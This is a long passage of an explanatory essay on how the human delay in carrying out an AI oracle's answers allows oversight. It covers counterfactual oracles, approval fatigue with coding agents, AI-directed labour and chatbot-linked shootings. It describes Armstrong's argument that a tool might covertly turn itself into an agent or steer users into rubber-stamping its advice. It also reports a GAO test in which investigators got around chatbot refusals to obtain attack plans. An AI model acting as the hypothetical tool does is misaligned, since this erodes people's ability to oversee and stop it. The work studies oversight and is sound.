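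Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution, the counterfactual oracle, forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally the system withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise it shuts the oracle down without a reward before people read the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. It learned to predict profits without its own influence, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts but not when investors did. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since whoever asked the question will read it.

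The method also works poorly for plans. If the oracle proposes a plan and the system withholds it, nobody carries it out, so there is no result to score. People can write the plan themselves and ask the oracle whether it will work, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that someone then has to try the plan even when the answer stays secret. If the plan might do irreversible harm, people have to carry it out without seeing the forecast that was meant to warn them.

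## The case that the human delay will shrink

Even with a well-designed oracle, the human delay protects people only as long as they carry out its answers themselves. Gwern expects them to stop, for two reasons. First, agents can act as well as advise, so they are worth more to their users. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds. Second, agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Karnofsky's tool would have to explain what data it lacked and wait for someone to fetch it, so the delay that gives people time to stop a plan would also slow the tool's learning.

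### Amdahl's law

A formula based on Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computers shows how much the human part of a job limits the gain from a faster AI:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the human share of the total time and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. However large s gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/h.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, making the program ten times faster makes the whole decision only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast program would make it only twice as fast. Gwern calls this a crippling disadvantage against rivals with no overseer, and thinks it helps explain why people at the trading firm Knight Capital could not stop its losses sooner.

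The human share can also grow without anyone working more slowly. Suppose a firm spends nine days planning a job and its staff spend one day carrying it out, so h is 10%. If an oracle cuts the planning to one hour, the job takes 25 hours, and the 24 hours of human work make up 96% of it. Removing the people would then shorten the job from 25 hours to one, whereas before the oracle it would have shortened the job only from ten days to nine.

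The staff still take a day, so anyone watching for harm has as long as before. Removing the staff would also save the same 24 hours with or without the oracle. If the firm carries out a plan only once and has no rival in sight, the pressure to remove them may hardly change. The pressure rises when the firm repeats the job or races a rival. In a 30-day month, the firm could finish three jobs without the oracle, 28 with the oracle and one team of staff, and 720 with the oracle and no staff.

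The firm could instead hire 24 teams to work in parallel. It would then finish about 720 jobs a month, each still with its one-day delay, and the delay would raise its wage bill instead of reducing its output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, draws a similar contrast between Amdahl's law, which is about doing the same work in less time, and Gustafson's law, which is about using extra computing power to do more work in the same time. But more teams do not help a firm that has to finish one particular job before a competitor does.

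Amdahl's formula also assumes that each part of a job waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to chip design, cautions that real work is less orderly. A faster program may save no time if its output was already waiting for a compulsory review. By the same reasoning, a firm saves no time by removing its clerk if the bank would hold the payment until morning anyway.

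Some evidence of how much waiting for people slows work comes from AI companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that sessions with its AI model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nothing else happened during the waits, removing them would make a session five times faster, while an infinitely fast Claude would make it at most 1.25 times faster. The real gain from removing the waits is probably smaller, since a user may leave one session waiting while working in another.

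### Replacing the person

Replacing people can improve decisions as well as speed them up. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people moved to only preparing openings before the game. By then, having a person choose the moves made a team weaker as well as slower.

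*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. In its model, people combine an AI's advice with what they already know, but overlook how much the two overlap, so they count some of the evidence twice. Above a certain level of capability, the AI alone makes better decisions than a person it assists. If the overlap is large, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than an unassisted person.

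Someone who no longer makes a decision more accurate may still take a day to carry it out, and a bank or supplier can use that day to object. But a firm has little reason to value this delay if other people would bear most of the harm. It will compare the time it saves by removing the person with the losses it expects to bear itself, and may remove them long before that is safe for anyone else.

Competition strengthens this incentive. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them. Pistillo and colleagues think the pressure is highest among leading AI companies, because they expect AI to help build its successors and an early lead could then become permanent. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People at the leading companies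 review less than 0.01% of what such agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that by 2027 or 2028 AI will develop its successors without people directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

### Keeping the person for a single act

The delay can also shrink with a person still carrying out the answers, if oracles come to supply processes that run on their own once started, as Armstrong expected in *Tools versus agents*. A clerk who would have placed twelve currency trades over two weeks would instead start a trading program with one keypress, and nobody would get to see the result of one trade before the next.

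Armstrong went further in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A tool that looks for the best plan has to work within its user's resources, which include money, energy, influence and the tool itself. The tool may be the most capable of these, so Armstrong reasoned that the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This could be part of the plan without being stated openly. The plan might copy the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. In the second case, people would still take every action but would hardly ever use their chance to refuse.

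One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Someone replied that a tool may suggest building an agent and then stop. Another reader thought future tools would probably descend from earlier tools that had not turned themselves into agents, and wanted research on whether to expect a sudden break in that pattern. In reply, someone defended the argument for a toy example but conceded that the real question was how far it generalises. Armstrong's argument also depends on the kind of ranking that favoured plan B in the previous section, since an oracle judged only on truth has no reason to prefer plans that give it more to do.

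Another reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change could happen without any scheming by the oracle, and coding tools have changed in a similar way.

### How carefully people approve

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, so the user reads a request and presses a key. These agents show how people behave when their part of the work has shrunk to a single step, though the agents are not oracles.

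Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains why the company wanted to relax this arrangement in its coding agent: if users must approve every step, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, a separate automated check decides which actions may go ahead. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default on several of its plans and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users had approved 97% of requests for approval. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

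Anthropic tested this more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its new default. But real users also avoid the requests, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

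The testers' refusal rate gives a rough estimate of the protection lost when an oracle packs ten steps into one script, as with plan A. A user with an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each of ten dangerous commands would stop the plan about 77% of the time, compared with 13.6% if a single command ran the whole script. In practice the ten chances would not be independent, because someone who approves the first command is likely to approve the second.

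Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to the internet or reading secret files, without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% among the rest, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. The data were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

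Developers may approve quickly because they have learned to trust the agent. Anthropic found that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval and that experienced users allow more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some tools also let a user approve a type of action once for the whole session, so the user no longer reviews each action of that type.

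Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires. People who mostly approve an AI's work get less practice at the task itself, so they are less able to recognise a mistake. If developers count approval as success in training, hasty approvals may also lead later systems to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This would again select plans for how likely people are to let them through, even if no developer intended it.

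Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan of many steps is running. They suggest having users record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and rotating people between tasks. Competition discourages most of these measures because they would make the human part slower or more expensive.

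Users scrutinize some proposals more than others, though. When Claude asked them to approve a plan instead of a single command, they rejected it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably reflected taste or misunderstanding rather than danger, but they show that people push back when they can see what a proposal is for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. An oracle that gives its answer as a plan in plain words may therefore get more scrutiny than one that supplies a command to paste.

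### Where people have stayed

Gwern predicts that people will choose to shorten the delay, but does not show that the delay fails while it exists. A firm that resists the pressure to shorten it keeps the protection. In the example with the oracle that plans in an hour, the staff still take a day, so a bank that needs six hours to query a payment has enough time. If the firm gives its staff one hour instead of 24, the bank no longer has enough time, even though the same people are still doing the work.

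Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he writes that "the pressure will always be there". In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as further reading, Eric Drexler doubts the economic prediction and expects specialised tools to win out over agents.

Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, although Gwern points out that human error causes most accidents and doubts that pilots make flights safer overall. The US Air Force kept human pilots for its drones while struggling to hire and retain enough of them. Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading those pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny, so keeping them did not necessarily mean that a person was still exercising judgement.

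Even at leading AI companies, senior staff still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, such as whether to deploy a model, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who expect companies to begin delegating these decisions soon. In software more widely, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined published instructions for agents that repeat a task without step-by-step prompting. It found that 36% included human approval, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production (on live systems). In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with the automated check switched on.

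## How fast people carry out AI instructions

All three views depend on how long people take to carry out an oracle's instructions, which researchers can measure. That time includes the wait before people start and the work itself. Experiments on AI advice mostly show whether people start, while a laboratory trial and an online market for errands give some idea of how long the work takes.

### What an oracle's answer can shorten

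Advice saves time when people would otherwise be thinking, searching or making mistakes. An oracle can pick a method that a team would have debated for weeks, warn against approaches that would fail, and answer a beginner's questions as they come up. It can't shorten a van's journey, the queue at a permit office or the time concrete takes to harden. It may still save time indirectly, for example by filling in the permit form correctly so that the office doesn't send it back.

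A simple formula separates these effects:

total time = P + N × (g + s)

P is the planning time, N is the number of steps people take (including failed ones), g is the time they spend deciding what to do before each step, and s is the time each step takes. An oracle can greatly reduce P, N and g without changing s.

Suppose a project needs six successful steps, and each attempt at a step takes five days. Without an oracle, people plan for 20 days, fail once before each success, and spend two days before every attempt deciding what to try. The project takes 20 + 12 × (2 + 5) = 104 days. If an oracle plans the project in a day and immediately names the right step each time, the project takes 1 + 6 × 5 = 31 days, even though people carry out each step no faster than before.

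If the project is harmful, this can reduce the time available to stop it. Suppose a watcher could recognise the harm when the fourth successful step begins, and that it can't be stopped after the sixth ends. The watcher has 33 days without the oracle, because two failed attempts and four pauses fall in that period, but only 15 days with it. A response that takes 20 days would therefore succeed without the oracle but come five days too late with it. If the oracle had shortened only the planning, the watcher would still have had 33 days. Failed attempts also leave traces, such as orders for equipment that goes unused, so preventing them removes some chances to notice the plan.

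### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid industrial growth to begin with "AI-directed human labour", followed by fully automated robot factories and eventually by very small machines that build things. In the first stage, AI could speed up physical work before robots replace people. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them in real time. It could also improve how whole factories run and coordinate many people on one project. They expect this stage to come first because it needs only better thinking from AI, not better robots.

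They estimate that it could raise total physical output about tenfold, by combining three gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimated increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to physical work |

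The three figures multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call the note rough and say they are uncertain how large the gains are. Their estimate depends on AI direction bringing average workers and firms close to the best ones. But some of the gap between workers comes from strength and practice, which instructions can't supply, and some of the gap between firms comes from better machines. If the best workers tend to work at the best firms, multiplying the gains may also count some of the advantage twice.

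Even if the tenfold figure is right, a given job would not take a tenth of the time. Only the first gain clearly makes a person faster, and it would cut a five-day step to two and a half days. Doubling the number of workers lets more jobs run at once. Better organisation could also do that, or it could shorten each job, for instance by removing the waits between steps.

Real-time direction would also remove most of the pauses in which workers decide what to do next and might ask what the work is for. But the cameras would record every step, which could help with oversight if anyone other than the AI and its operator could see the recordings.

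### How soon people act on advice

People can act within minutes if the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Some participants talked with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, and a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

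The AI may have got these people to act without changing their minds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An oracle may therefore get quick action most easily from users who already want to do what it suggests, and those users may also be the least likely to look for problems.

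Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 study bonus to charity, but that is another small, quick action.

More demanding advice takes longer to follow, but many people still do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a partner company. Most participants had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also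 received some suggestions. Most people who were going to act had therefore done so within three weeks, and some perhaps on the same day.

Higher stakes did not reliably make people more cautious. Luettgau and colleagues rated the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and more than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that an odd instruction may not make users stop and think. But the results rely on self-reports, and the researchers' software replaced advice it flagged as harmful before participants saw it, so the trial did not test whether people would refuse a harmful instruction.

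A more recent experiment found that advice had no statistically significant effect on what people did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants said how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

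Maier and colleagues did not instruct the AI in this experiment to persuade anyone. When they asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, because it adapted to what each person seemed to want. An oracle that mostly agrees with its users will not change their actions much. That agreement protects people from an oracle with aims of its own, but not from a user who already wants to cause harm.

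People also follow advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. After seeing an AI's recommendation, 81% changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. A short explanation made no detectable difference. A bad explanation may matter more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

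When people follow only part of an oracle's harmful advice, the effect depends on the plan. Someone who makes half of a reckless investment bears roughly half the risk. If a plan needs every step, people who carry out only half of them may achieve nothing, or may have to go back to the oracle for a correction, which takes more time.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some advice takes skill as well as willingness to carry out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on biology tasks chosen because of concerns about misuse. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models from three companies.

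Four of the 77 people with a language model completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with a model tended to get further through the intermediate steps. They also completed one task about six days sooner, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion times for the other tasks or for the core tasks as a whole.

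The same kind of help makes much more difference for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This may be partly because laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

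People with a language model also first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. If an order is the first recognisable sign of a harmful project, placing it a week earlier gives a watcher an extra week to act only if the point of no return stays on the same date. If the work after the order takes as long as before, the point of no return also comes a week earlier, and the watcher gains no time.

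The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. They should make fewer mistakes in their advice, which would reduce failed attempts, but they can't shorten the waiting in some laboratory work. The trial also shows little about trained staff, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked.

### AI systems that hire people

A user without the right skills, or in the wrong city, can pay someone else to carry out a step. The website RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an early case in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. An AI that posts and pays for a job is an agent, not an oracle, but a user with an oracle's plan could post the same job.

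Most of the site's customers seem to be people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from a human and 72 as coming from an agent or bot. Nobody can verify these labels from public data. About half the jobs required action in the physical world. The listings don't show the work or the payment, so they can't be used to calculate how long jobs took.

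*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) gives the length of two completed jobs. In Budapest, someone was paid $70 to hold up a sign for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", although an artist had posted the listing. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing didn't explain why, so the job is a harmless example of the problem with splitting a plan, which is that people may do their part without knowing its purpose.

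Finding a worker may not add much delay. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, which suggests that it had more job seekers than jobs. But these jobs are simple errands, and a requester who needs a trained technician or a licensed worker may wait much longer.

### Parallel hands

One person's slowness matters much less when many people act on the same answer at once. If a plan consists of n separate steps that each take time t, and k people share them equally, the work takes about:

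time = (n / k) × t

One person would need 500 hours to carry out a plan with 500 one-hour steps, but 500 people could finish it in an hour if no step depended on another. Adding people doesn't shorten a wait between steps, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

Many people can quickly carry out an AI's advice without anyone organising them, as navigation apps show. Suppose a crash blocks a motorway and an app sends 2,000 drivers the same recommendation to use a side road that can carry 600 cars an hour. If half of them take the advice over the next 30 minutes, 1,000 cars arrive in the time the road could handle 300. Each driver has only glanced at a screen and made a turn. One person bringing all 1,000 cars there, at 15 minutes each, would need 250 hours, which would give residents plenty of time to object.

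Advice that is good for any one driver may cause a jam when many follow it. Drivers can change course, but many won't see the queue until they are in it. Some drivers refusing the advice doesn't help much, since the road jammed even though half of them ignored the app. The 2023 bank run was likewise fast because many depositors acted at once. By contrast, if a plan needs one particular person to do every step, that person can stop it by refusing.

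Shared advice comes from a single source, so one change there can stop it. Residents can't talk to 1,000 drivers, but the company that runs the app can stop recommending the road to all of them. That helps only if the company finds out in time and is willing to act.

Errand marketplaces make it possible to deliberately hire many people to work at the same time. A single RentAHuman listing can offer places to many workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active public listings on February 20, 2026, and interpreted the homepage's total of 12,049 as the number of places for workers over the site's history. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile doesn't guarantee that someone is available.

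An oracle with many users may not need to hire anyone. If it had the petition study's conversation with a million people at once, and the 12.8-point effect held, about 128,000 more of them would sign the petition within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it may be hard to get so many people to engage without paying them, but people who use an oracle every day already engage with it.

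### How long human steps take

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports estimates from people with relevant job experience of how long 12,078 examples of ordinary work tasks normally take. Most estimates were between one and ten hours, but they ranged from less than a minute to more than a week. The survey covered only tasks that involve text and that a language model could probably speed up by at least 10%, so many may now take less time.

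Building things takes much longer. An appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build, but notes that people have built very ambitious ones in less than a year when they really tried. So even this delay depends partly on how much effort people put into shortening it.

The following table puts these durations in order.

| Human step | Duration | Source |
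|---|---|---|
| The quickest text-based work tasks | Less than a minute | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* |
| Discussing a donation with an AI before deciding | About 4 minutes | Maier and colleagues |
| Talking with an AI before signing a petition | About 7 minutes | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Walking in circles and filming it | 10 minutes | Pérez Colomé |
| Holding a sign in a city square | 2 hours | Pérez Colomé |
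| Most text-based work tasks | 1 to 10 hours | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* |
| The longest text-based work tasks | More than a week | *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* |
| Acting on personal advice | Within 2 to 3 weeks for most people | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Completing a demanding laboratory project as a novice | More than 8 weeks for over 90% of people | Hong and colleagues |
| Building a factory | 1 to 2 years | Forethought |

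## Whether anyone notices in time and steps in

A plan that takes people weeks to carry out gives others weeks to stop it, but someone has to notice the harm and decide to act. Two shootings, in Canada and Florida, show how that can fail. Before each one, the person police identified as the attacker had discussed violence with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT only answered questions, as an oracle does. A user who wants to cause harm won't change course to prevent it, so stopping either attack depended on someone else stepping in.

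### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the Canadian police, according to 444.hu's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that OpenAI's standard for contacting the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The leaders decided the case did not meet that standard, and the company banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at a school.

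OpenAI flagged the messages and banned the account within the same month. If the flagged messages were the recognisable sign, at least 225 days remained before the attack. Even if the police had taken a month to respond, the time margin would have been at least 195 days. But the company decided not to call the police, so the margin was negative.

Alternatively, the messages may not yet have revealed a plan. Many people write about violence and never commit any, and OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. If so, the recognisable sign came later, and the failure was in not noticing it. According to the magazine Mother Jones, the attacker went on discussing violence through a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered that account only after the attack. Banning the first account removed one source of help, but it also meant the company could no longer see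 what the user was asking.

OpenAI's standard used up much of the time, because a company that refers only imminent threats has to wait until little time is left. If "imminent" means within a week, waiting uses up all but seven of the 225 days.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But they had not seen the messages, and OpenAI may not have known about the visits. A referral would at least have brought these two pieces of evidence together.

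### Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones obtained his ChatGPT logs, which contain more than 6,600 messages he sent over the previous 12 months. He used ChatGPT for coursework and to talk about video games, sports and religion, but in dozens of conversations he showed loneliness, suicidal thoughts or an interest in extremist violence. He asked his last question about three minutes before the attack.

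The time available depends on which of these messages counts as the recognisable sign. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that outsiders need three days to respond.

| Possible sign | Time available | Time margin |
|---|---|---|
| He defends political violence | About a year | About 362 days |
| He asks about a deadly act he imagines committing | About a month | About 27 days |
| He asks a series of questions about guns and mass shootings | Nearly 3 hours | About minus 69 hours |
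| He asks his last question | About 3 minutes | About minus 72 hours |

The clearest signs came far too late for the police to help. The early signs left plenty of time but were much weaker, since a student might defend political violence in a seminar. The messages might have been alarming months earlier if somebody had read them together. OpenAI said it identified the account after learning of the attack in late April 2025. It has not said whether its automated system had ever flagged the account.

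On the final morning, only something as fast as the chatbot could have responded in time. An automated check can refuse a question or end a conversation within seconds, but the attacker would still have been armed. When one victim's widow sued, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information available elsewhere on the internet, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*. If so, a refusal might have delayed the attacker by a few minutes.

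### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles such cases. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. The most serious cases are investigated further. OpenAI's criteria for notifying the police allow for users who do not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack, which reduces the evidence needed for a referral. But the company still waits to notify the police until it sees an imminent and credible risk.

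OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, which works out to roughly one referral in three months for every 4.5 million weekly users. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is too few or too many without knowing how many users were planning violence. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

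Two of OpenAI's referrals are public in some detail. In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* reports that state police arrested him on June 19, 2026, three days after the justice ministry's cybercrime unit sent them the case. Police believed he meant to kill the boy before June 20. If they were right, they arrested him at most a day before he would have acted, and one more slow handover between agencies could have made the arrest too late.

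But they may have been wrong. The farmer denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody, as delays in the investigation slowed the court process, and was then released without charges under electronic monitoring. Investigators were still testing items from his property to learn whether he had taken any practical steps.

In the other case, in Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and claimed to have bought guns. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun.

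These cases show that a referral can pass from a company through the FBI to local police before a stated deadline. They can't show that either man would have killed anyone, which is true of every prevented attack. Both men stated their intentions openly, so the cases reveal little about users who hide theirs.

OpenAI now has a stronger financial reason to act. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police before the shooting. Thirty other new lawsuits over the shooting brought consumer-harm cases against OpenAI to more than 50, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). In October, the attorneys general of eight US states also sued, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users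 plan violence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. A company that expects to pay for staying silent will probably call the police sooner and report more people who pose no danger.

### An undercover test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO released the results in November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). All four chatbots at first refused requests or set off other safeguards. The investigators got around these with common techniques and obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. Experts and site visits helped them confirm that the plans were largely viable.

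The developers did not know about the test, so it also gave some indication of whether they would notice. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. At best, some of the companies noticed something, but none prevented the investigators from getting a plan.

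A real attacker would still have had to carry out the plans that GAO investigators got from chatbots. Kevin Walsh, who directs such audits at GAO, points out in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user. A company that suspends the attacker's account a day later could still give the police time to act if it also calls them, but suspension alone leaves the attacker with the plan. GAO carried out no attack, so its test does not show whether a shop assistant or a neighbour would have noticed the preparations.

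Some of the plans contained mistakes, such as misplaced roads on a map and the wrong date for an event. An attacker who visited the site could have corrected them.

GAO accepted Anthropic's criticism that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO also did not measure how long the same planning would take with an ordinary search engine. The companies have since updated their systems. OpenAI repeated the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses with its newer model GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. Better refusals keep some plans from reaching users, but they don't help anyone notice a user who already has one.

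### Who usually notices

Plots from before people could ask a chatbot for help show who tends to discover harmful plans. *Building on Clues*, a 2010 report by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examined 86 foiled and completed terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by police or members of the public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots. The decisive clue often came from someone near the plotters who saw or heard something odd.

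However, people close to an attacker do not always prevent the attack. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks that had gone ahead. In 81% of them, at least one other person, mostly friends, schoolmates or siblings, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack. As at OpenAI in June 2025, people had noticed something, but the information did not lead to action that prevented the attack.

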